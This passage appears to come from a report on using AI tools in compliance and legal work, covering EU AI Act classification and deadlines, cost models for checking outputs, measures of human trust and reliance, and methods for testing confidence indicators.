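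Most compliance tools probably fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, includes a use case listed in Annex III of the Act. The list is exhaustive and covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice. It does not include answering regulatory questions or comparing a policy with a rule. A law firm's research tool also seems to fall outside the list, since the justice entry covers tools that assist judicial authorities or help resolve disputes out of court.

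A compliance tool can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act when it is used to assess people. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness, but that entry doesn't cover tools that assess only companies. A tool that evaluates employees' conduct could fall under the entries on employment. Adding a human reviewer does not change a tool's classification, because the European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

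Providers can claim an exemption for tools that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not for tools that profile people. They also cannot exempt one module of a larger system if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about someone. For example, if a workflow sorts employees' conflict-of-interest disclosures, rates the employees and recommends action against them, its provider could not claim the exemption for the sorting step alone.

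General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose tool has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly excludes them in all the relevant documentation. A compliance team might then find that its everyday assistant is high-risk because the vendor also advertises it for recruitment. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so the guidelines may still change.

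The duties for systems on the Annex III list do not apply yet. The 2026 AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives a date of 2 August 2028. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

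The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which applies to every organisation using AI, whatever the risk class. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, which a firm can do without showing that anyone has become better at spotting errors.

### When a check pays for itself

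A little algebra can make "in proportion" precise. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right and *L* the loss if someone uses a wrong one. Let *d* be the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, and *c* the cost of a check. A user who accepts every output unchecked loses (1 − *p*)*L* per output on average. If she checks, she pays *c* and still suffers the loss from the errors she misses, so the average cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper option when

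*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

On the 100 yes-or-no questions about a firm's duties, the tool was right 90 times, so *p* = 0.9. Suppose the officer catches 80 percent of errors and each check takes €40 of her time. If a wrong answer costs the firm *L*, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.08*L*, which exceeds €40 when *L* is above €500. If *L* is €1,000, accepting all 100 answers costs €10,000. Checking them all costs €6,000, made up of €4,000 for her time and €2,000 for the two errors she misses.

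Suppose a specialist, such as an outside lawyer, catches 95 percent of errors and charges €300 an answer. If the firm sends answers to the specialist instead of the officer, it pays €260 more for each and catches another 15 percent of the errors. This is worth the money when 0.15 × 0.1 × *L* exceeds €260, which happens when *L* is above about €17,300. The table gives the total cost of each policy for 100 answers.

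| Loss per wrong answer used | Accept all | Officer checks all | Specialist checks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €2,000 | €4,400 | €30,100 |
| €1,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €30,500 |
| €5,000 | €50,000 | €14,000 | €32,500 |
| €20,000 | €200,000 | €44,000 | €40,000 |

At €5,000, the specialist costs far less than having no check, but more than twice as much as the officer. A firm that compared the specialist only with having no check would escalate too often.

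The loss from a wrong answer depends on how someone uses it. Wrongly concluding that a reporting duty does not apply to the firm may do little harm in notes for an internal discussion, but it could be very expensive in a policy that the firm applies to thousands of transactions. An answer that was fine to accept for one use may therefore need a check when a colleague reuses it for another.

The formula assumes that a guaranteed cost of €100 is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing €1,000. This suits a large firm with many small risks better than a small firm facing a single ruinous one. The formula also assumes that every wrong answer someone uses causes the same loss, that correcting a caught error is free, and that the officer never rejects a right answer.

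If we relax the last assumption, so that she wrongly rejects 5 percent of right answers and each rejection wastes €200 of work, the average cost of a check rises by 0.05 × 0.9 × €200 = €9. The threshold then rises from €500 to about €610. Automated checkers can make this mistake much more often. Williams describes a test of citation checkers in which the one that found the most errors (83 percent) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

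### Where the formula misleads

The officer probably does not know her own *d*, and a wrong guess matters. If she catches only 40 percent of errors and each missed error costs €1,000, she spends €4,000 on checking to catch four errors and misses six. The total cost is €10,000, the same as if she had checked nothing. The threshold is just as sensitive to *p*, which varies widely from task to task. With *d* at 0.8, the threshold is €5,000 for a tool that is right 99 percent of the time and €125 for one that is right 60 percent of the time.

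Omissions lower *d*. Suppose five of the ten wrong answers contain a false statement, and she catches four of these. The other five leave out something that changes the result, and she catches one. Her *d* is now 0.5 and the threshold rises to €800. For an important answer, she needs a better check, such as a list of the firm's obligations that somebody drew up without the tool, or another way of doing the work. She should not check less because the errors have become harder to find, although the formula, taken literally, implies that she should.

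The formula leaves out that second option because it only compares checking with not checking. Williams gives a fuller list for a lawyer for whom verification would take a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, or split it up and use the tool only for parts that she can verify. She can also verify everything, even if that means redoing the work, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. Splitting the task seems the most promising for compliance work. The officer could have the tool find and quote the relevant articles, which she can check quickly, and decide for herself whether they apply to the firm.

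Some duties to check don't depend on *L*. Where New York's model rule applies, a lawyer has to check for invented cases even if the dispute is over a few hundred dollars, and signing without a review would make the certificate false. A firm also may not skip a legally required check and accept the fine. Its estimate of *L* may also leave out losses to other people, such as a customer whose account a bank closes because the tool misread a rule. The calculation is useful for deciding how much to check beyond the legal minimum, and it should include those losses.

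### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) questions whether using the tool was worthwhile in the first place, arguing that its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Language models have no built-in connection to the facts and their workings are opaque, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including to the court, so they must verify the output by hand. The tool's net value is the efficiency gain minus the effort of this verification, and more important outputs need more verification.

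Yuvaraj's commentary for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), fairly treats it as a hypothesis that checking AI output can offset the time the tool saves. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of legal research that would normally take ten hours. A model returns 25 citations, and the lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point. The article suggests that this could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, checking would take about two hours, and the tool would save most of a working day. Both checking times are guesses, and the argument depends on which is closer.

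Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues, so AI only changes where the checking happens. It criticizes the paper it answers for having no time-and-motion data and for drawing its evidence from unsuitable general-purpose tools. The criticism about data is justified, but the reply offers little evidence of its own that editing and verifying a draft is faster than writing one. A practising lawyer commented that searching for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find, and that traditional research never produced this problem. He added that the tool's omissions contribute as much to the verification burden as the material it includes.

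That last point is the strongest one for the paradox. The officer can check a quotation much faster than she could find the passage herself, so a tool that finds passages can save time even if she checks every one. To confirm that the tool has found all the relevant duties, she may have to search the rulebook again, in which case it has saved her no time. The time needed for verification therefore depends on the kind of output, and there is no obvious reason why it should rise in step with the efficiency gain. Leigh Vickery of the company Level Legal takes a similar middle position in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), calling verification light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

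Slaw also points out that people make mistakes without AI, and adding these to the calculation shows when the paradox holds. Suppose the officer can answer a question unaided for €100 and gets 1 percent wrong. Her average cost per question is €100 + 0.01*L*. With the tool and a check it is €40 + 0.02*L*, ignoring the price of the tool, because errors get through on two questions in 100. The tool is cheaper up to a loss of €6,000. Above that, the extra errors cost more than the time she saves, so she does better on her own, much as Yuvaraj predicts for important work. But if she gets 3 percent wrong unaided, the tool with a check is cheaper at any *L* and the paradox disappears. The choice for high-stakes work therefore depends on whether a person checking a tool makes more mistakes than the same person working alone, which neither side of this debate has measured.

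### Procedure in place of evidence

The formula's three unknowns are how often a tool fails (1 − *p*), how badly it fails (*L*), and how likely someone is to catch the failure (*d*). Williams finds that evidence on all three is missing for legal work. New York's legal institutions repeatedly call for such evidence but, without it, prescribe procedures such as mandatory training, written policies, approval of tools and human review.

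Several of these procedures offer less assurance than they seem to. Approval by the courts' technology division means that an AI tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. Some guidance advises lawyers to consult specialists, but the specialists have no settled body of evidence to rely on either. Legal aid organisations are advised to track how many outputs a reviewer accepts at first reading, though a high figure might mean either that the tool is good or that the reviewer is lenient.

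Williams's main example of a failed procedure is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case from Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy that required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams faults the policy for not specifying how much verification this tool and task required. The case does not show this very clearly, because a lawyer hardly needs an error rate to know that he should look up the cases he cites. The firm may have had a good policy that he did not follow. The argument is more convincing for errors that a quick look won't reveal, such as a misread exception, because even a conscientious reviewer needs to know where the tool tends to go wrong.

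Procedures can also reduce errors before anyone has measured their effect. A rule that staff must open every cited article, or compare each summary with a prepared list of topics, will probably raise *d*, even if nobody knows by how much. Without measurement, though, a firm can't tell which procedures are worth their cost, and it may keep adding review steps that catch few errors.

Williams finds adequate evidence in one area of legal technology, electronic discovery, where lawyers use software to pick out the relevant documents from a large collection. The collection is fixed, experts can review a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so measuring the software's rate shows whether it meets the standard. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade. Generated documents differ on all three counts, and Williams is pessimistic about measuring them the same way.

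Some compliance work is more like electronic discovery than drafting a brief, because its outputs are labels that an expert can check. When a team compares its policies with a fixed list of obligations, each comparison gets a label such as "compliant" or "gap". An expert can relabel a random sample without seeing the tool's answers, and the team can use the results to estimate *p* for that task, including how many gaps the tool missed and how many it invented. The team would have to repeat the exercise when the vendor changes the model or the regulator changes the rules. This method would not work for a ten-page investigation report, because two experts might disagree about what a correct version would contain.

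## How trust and reliance are measured

An expert can estimate how often a tool is wrong by relabeling a sample of its outputs, but finding out whether staff trust it to the right degree also requires measuring their trust. Researchers either ask people how much they trust a system or watch what they do with its advice. The two kinds of measure agree only loosely, and neither can show whether trust is calibrated unless the researcher also knows when the tool was right.

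### Asking people how much they trust a tool

In 2000, Jian and colleagues published the Trust in Automation scale, a widely used questionnaire. It has 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Agreeing with a wary statement lowers the score. In 2025, McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three statements, and this short form, S-TIAS, is quick enough to use after every task. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), both versions predict how willing people are to rely on a system, but neither measures how competently they use it.

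In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a questionnaire specifically for language models. They surveyed 1,000 Americans, 521 of whom had used such a model. They chose six statements using half of these users' answers and tested them on the other half. The statements fall into two groups, closeness and reliance. One closeness item asks whether people would feel dismay if they lost access to the model, and one reliance item asks whether they can count on it not to do careless work. This grouping fitted the second half's answers well, and the answers within each group were consistent (0.89 and 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect). But the two groups correlated at 0.94, so they seem to measure nearly the same thing. The reliance items also measure an attitude rather than behavior,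 because nobody observed what the respondents did.

Some items are poorly suited to compliance work. Agreeing that "the last word is always mine" raises a person's trust score, even though a cautious reviewer would also agree with it. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the item's opening words, which mention trusting the model's results overall. They also dropped a statement about competence and hallucinations, which would probably have been the most useful one for a compliance team, because it didn't clearly belong to either group.

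A questionnaire score, like any other measure of trust, can show calibration only when compared with the tool's performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and included only those that both measured trust and specified the system's ability. They argue that without knowing the system's ability, nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate.

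Even when a tool's accuracy is known, it can't be compared directly with a trust rating such as 6 out of 7, because no rule converts the rating into a percentage. Some studies instead check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This tests the resolution of their trust, but they could still trust both systems too much. A simpler option for a compliance team is to ask staff how many of the next 100 answers on a particular task they expect to be right, then compare their guesses with the number the tool gets right.

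People's self-reports also predict their behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only about 18 percent of the variation. Self-ratings of skill are even weaker predictors. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test results and found a correlation of 0.055, statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three studies came from one research program, so the figure is tentative. Still, a firm that wants to know how well its staff check AI output should probably not rely only on asking them.

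### Answering before and after the advice

Researchers often observe reliance directly by having people answer a question, showing them the tool's answer, and letting them answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up with the same right answer as the tool recognised good advice or already knew the answer.

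Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the questions on which the person and the tool initially disagree and one of them is right. They define two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of questions on which the person switches to the tool's answer, out of those where she started wrong and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share on which she keeps her own answer, out of those where she started right and the tool was wrong.

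Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Suppose a reviewer answers the 100 yes-or-no questions about her firm's duties before seeing the tool's answers. She gets 78 right, and the tool gets 90.

| First answers | Questions | What the reviewer does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | Keeps the shared answer | 70 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | Switches on 18 | 18 |
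| Only the reviewer right | 8 | Holds firm on 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

Her RAIR is 18/20, or 0.9, and her RSR is 4/8, or 0.5. She and the tool together get 92 right, more than either gets alone, so she meets Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance. But she accepted six of the tool's ten errors, so her firm would be wrong to conclude from the 92 that she is good at catching them.

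Researchers disagree on how many times she over-relied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the ratios above, and another ten used an older method that counts every wrong answer the person accepts. The older method gives six cases of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues would count four, because on the other two questions the tool only confirmed a mistake she had already made. Their count better shows how the tool affected her judgement, but all six wrong answers would end up in the firm's records.

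The two ratios can also change independently. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39, while RSR did not change significantly. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire was almost the same in both groups, at about 4.4, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, and averaging the two ratios could have hidden both effects.

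These ratios require many questions because most are excluded from the calculation. The reviewer's RSR is based on only eight, and keeping the initial answer on one more of them would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.625. To get more disagreements to study, Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which their AI was right only half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86 percent. But people may treat advice differently when half of it is wrong.

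For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the tool:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (tool's answer − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the tool's. If an officer estimates that closing a policy gap will take 20 days, the tool estimates 40, and she settles on 35, her weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The measure leaves out the true answer, so it can't show whether she moved too far. If the work takes 22 days, her first estimate was better and she should have moved much less. Weight of advice is also undefined when the person and the tool start with the same figure.

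### Telling good answers from bad

A reviewer can accept many right answers because she recognises them or because she accepts almost everything. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two explanations. It starts from the share of right outputs a person accepts, *H*, and the share of wrong outputs she accepts, *F*. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

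sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is zero if a user accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. Bias is zero if she favours neither accepting nor rejecting answers, and negative if she leans towards accepting them.

The reviewer accepts 88 of the tool's 90 right answers and 6 of its 10 wrong ones, so *H* is 0.978 and *F* is 0.6. Her sensitivity is 2.01 − 0.25 = 1.76, and her bias is −1.13, which means she strongly tends to accept the tool's answers. Part of that sensitivity comes from questions she would have answered correctly without the tool. On the 28 questions where she and the tool first disagreed, *H* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.5, and her sensitivity falls to 1.28.

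A strong lean towards accepting isn't necessarily a fault. If accepting a wrong answer is exactly as costly as rejecting a right one, the best bias for someone with her sensitivity and a tool that is right 90 percent of the time is about −1.25, so she is nearly ideal. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much, which is easy to imagine in compliance, the best bias is about −0.33. With no more skill than she has now, she would then catch about seven of the ten errors, but she would also reject about ten right answers. (These figures assume the standard version of the theory, and an *F* based on ten wrong answers is a rough estimate.)

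When a tool is usually right, people can improve their overall score for appropriate reliance by accepting more of its advice, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. This matters when a firm changes a tool and wants to know whether the change helped. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

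### Where the losses come from

The usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose a person using an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. This suggests she should have followed the AI more often. Yet most of her mistakes may come from accepting its wrong advice, which suggests she followed it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it.

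One approach defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which she goes with its answer. It then compares her result with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice between her answer and the AI's. The gap between the two results consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

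On the 100 questions, the best simple policy is always to follow the tool, which gives 90 right answers. An ideal decision-maker who could tell who was right in every disagreement would get 98, because the tool and the reviewer were both wrong on the other two. By using her own judgement, the reviewer could therefore add at most eight right answers to the tool's 90, and she adds two.

The missing six answers depend on how often the reviewer follows the tool and how well she chooses when to follow it. She follows it in 22 of 28 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker follows it in 20. Someone who followed it 22 times but chose perfectly when to do so would accept all 20 of its right answers and only two wrong ones, for a total of 96 correct answers. Her reliance loss is therefore 98 − 96 = 2 answers, and her discrimination loss is 96 − 92 = 4. Guo and colleagues divide these by the possible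 gain of eight, giving 0.25 and 0.5. Reminding her that the tool makes mistakes might reduce the reliance loss, but to reduce the discrimination loss she needs help working out which answers are wrong.

The ceiling of 98 is on the high side, because it is calculated as if a reviewer could always tell from the available information who is right. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound and also estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases. If the ceiling were lower, some of the reviewer's apparent losses would be errors that nobody could have avoided.

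Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would have added very little. Such an experiment can test whether people defer to a better adviser, but it provides little evidence about whether a person and a tool can do better together.

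The third experiment shows that asking for a first answer, as the two-step method does, can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some had to make a prediction before seeing the AI's. This group's reliance was closer to the ideal level than that of people who saw the AI's prediction straight away, though the group was slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a procedure with several steps, and 20 tested novices. A compliance officer usually sees the tool's answer first and knows the subject, so her RAIR and RSR at work could be higher or lower than laboratory figures.

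Guo and colleagues' framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, so researchers would have to score a partly accepted draft claim by claim.

### Watching how people work

Scores like these are available only after the work is finished. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance while people were still working. The finding about hesitation mentioned earlier comes from this study. Its 77 participants, recruited at two universities, ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the model's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and told the model to defend them. They scored over-reliance on these two tasks by how many of the errors remained in the finished work.

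A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups associated with high or low scores. When planning the trip, heavy over-reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Those who over-relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. In the ranking task, heavy over-reliers went back to the model for each item, while others read its answer once and did the ranking themselves. People who first read the task carefully tended to over-rely less on the article and trip tasks.

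These patterns are plausible warning signs, but a firm shouldn't use them to judge individual employees. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that the 15-minute limit may have encouraged some of the hasty behaviour. They also gave each person one score per task and applied it to every stretch of activity, so a minute of copying may have had nothing to do with the errors that remained. In compliance work, copying can even be the careful choice, because an officer who needs the exact wording of an article should paste it unchanged from the official text.

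### What an organisation can measure

Most offices do not record what an employee would have answered without the tool, so they can't calculate RAIR or RSR from ordinary work. They can log edits, overrides and the time people spend on sources, and they can have an expert recheck a sample of finished work.

Edits are easy to count but hard to interpret, because an officer may rewrite every sentence of a draft for style and keep its wrong conclusion, or reverse the answer by changing "must" to "need not". A reviewer therefore has to separate changes in meaning from changes in style, at least in a sample.

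Logs can also record whether anyone opened the article the tool cited, and for how long. If nobody opened it, nobody checked the answer against it, unless they used a copy the system doesn't track. A long visit is harder to interpret, because the reader may be careful or confused. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, so time spent on sources may partly reflect distrust. The logs don't record whether the reader found any errors in the answer.

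The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, does not show whether the rejections were correct, though it is probably the most tempting figure to put in a management report. The reviewer rejected six of the tool's 100 answers, four of them wrong and two of them right. With the same 6 percent override rate, she would have finished with 96 right answers if all six had been wrong and 84 if all six had been right. A falling rate is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking its answers.

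Rechecking a sample provides the missing information if the sample includes both accepted and overridden outputs. Suppose a team handles 1,000 yes-or-no answers in a quarter and overrides 60. An expert who doesn't know what the tool or the staff decided rechecks all 60 and a random 100 of the 940 accepted answers. She finds that 40 of the overrides were justified and that 6 of the 100 accepted answers were wrong, which suggests about 56 errors among all 940. The tool therefore made about 96 errors, of which staff caught 40, or 42 percent. This estimates *d*, the share of errors caught, which the officer in the earlier cost calculation had to guess.

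The estimate is rough because the sample is small. With 6 errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate among accepted answers could reasonably be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent, so staff may have caught between a quarter and two thirds of the tool's errors. A larger sample would narrow the range, and the team could combine samples from several quarters if neither the tool nor the task had changed.

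## How confidence indicators are produced and tested

An expert can estimate how many of a tool's answers are wrong by rechecking a sample, but staff still have to work out which ones. To help them, some tools attach a confidence indicator, a number, label, colour or phrase meant to show how likely an output is to be right. The indicator can come from the model's internal probabilities, from asking the model how confident it is, from comparing several of its answers, or from another program. A team can test every kind of indicator the same way, by comparing it with an expert's marking of the same answers.

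### Calibration and discrimination

Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are right at that confidence. If a calibrated model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 of them are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence indicator separates right outputs from wrong ones. An indicator can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

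Suppose the tool states a confidence for each of its 100 yes-or-no answers about the firm's duties.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 68 | 2 | 97.1% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 8 | 73.3% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the gap between the share right and the average confidence in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all answers:

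ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.7 × |0.971 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.733 − 0.90| = 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.065. Nearly all the harm lies in the 90% group, even though the overall figure sounds small. An officer who took that group's label at face value would expect three errors, but there are eight.

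The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, so a vendor could honestly report more than one figure for the same answers. Many studies use ten confidence bands of equal width, which would put all 100 answers in the 90 to 100 percent band. Their average confidence is 93.5 percent and 90 percent are right, so the ECE would fall to 0.035.

Now suppose the tool states 90 percent confidence on every answer. Its ECE is zero because 90 of the 100 answers are right. The tool is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help anyone choose which answers to check because they are all the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, using a model that always states 70 percent.

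The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. The tool with two confidence levels scores 0.087 and the one that always states 90 percent scores 0.090, so the more useful tool scores slightly better despite its worse calibration. Accuracy also affects the score, so a poor score doesn't always indicate poor calibration.

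A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the tool that always states 90 percent and 0.78 for the tool with two levels. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

A compliance team is unlikely to find calibration results in a model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the reports included any.

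### Token probabilities

The methods differ widely in what they cost and what access they need.

| Source of the indicator | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The model's internal probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | The model's text |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Often five to ten times as many answers, plus comparing them | The model's text |
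| Trained estimator | Marked answers and a training run | A model that the firm can train |
| Second model as judge | One more query per answer | The text of question and answer |
| Retrieval score | None, as the search already computes it | The search system's scores |

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that it writes. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Because this product shrinks as an answer gets longer, testers usually use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The result can be informative when the answer is just "yes" or "no".

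When a model writes a paragraph, token probability mostly measures how predictable the wording is. "The firm must file" and "the firm is required to file" mean the same thing, but the model has to split the available probability between them. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities became more informative on multiple-choice questions as models improved, but not on open-ended ones.

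The score also changes with the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and varied only the prompt. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. If a vendor rewords its prompt, an old cut-off for "high confidence" may no longer be valid.

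Many commercial services hide these probabilities. A user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that the probabilities disappeared when the model had to reply in a fixed data format. The user also noted that OpenAI does not support them for reasoning output.

### Confidence in numbers and words

The simplest way to produce a confidence indicator is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the estimate is also generated text and can be wrong, just as the answer can. In Kim and Kang's tests, when the researchers supplied the answers, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones.

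Models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models identical answers, sometimes as the model's reply and sometimes as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A tool can therefore reduce overconfidence simply by presenting the answer as the user's when it asks the model to rate its confidence.

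Some indicators express confidence in words such as "probably". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They used the program to test models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Without special instructions, the models' hedges contained little information. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but the same instruction hardly changed GPT-5's results.

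People may interpret even a well-chosen hedge differently. Tao and colleagues note that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30 percent or 70 percent confidence. Their program predicts the average interpretation, which may differ from a particular officer's.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A tool can also put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Since different wordings can express the same answer, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement in meaning. Software samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

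semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers say that the firm must file a report and two say that it is exempt, the entropy is 0.97 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If all five agree, it is zero.

Sampling a model's answer several times can expose uncertainty that token probabilities miss. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model gave the token "D" a probability close to 1, but the correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.92 bits.

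Semantic entropy fails when the model repeats the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning across samples were wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (0.58). Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states did much better (0.77 to 0.92).

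This problem particularly affects compliance tools that use retrieval. If the search misses the small-firm exemption, the model can generate five answers from the same incomplete passages, all with the conclusion that the firm of forty people must file. The entropy is then zero. Rewording the question and searching again might retrieve the exemption.

### Trained estimators

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers had to train a model to recognise its errors, not just ask it how confident it was. They collected about 20,000 answers from models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, marked each as right or wrong, and trained the models to predict the mark. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat simpler methods, and the gains slowed after about 5,000.

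The most effective version adjusts the model itself, which a firm usually cannot do with a closed commercial model. But one model can learn to score another's answers, and Mistral 7B sometimes predicted LLaMA-2's errors better than LLaMA-2 did. A firm could therefore train an open model to score a commercial model's answers.

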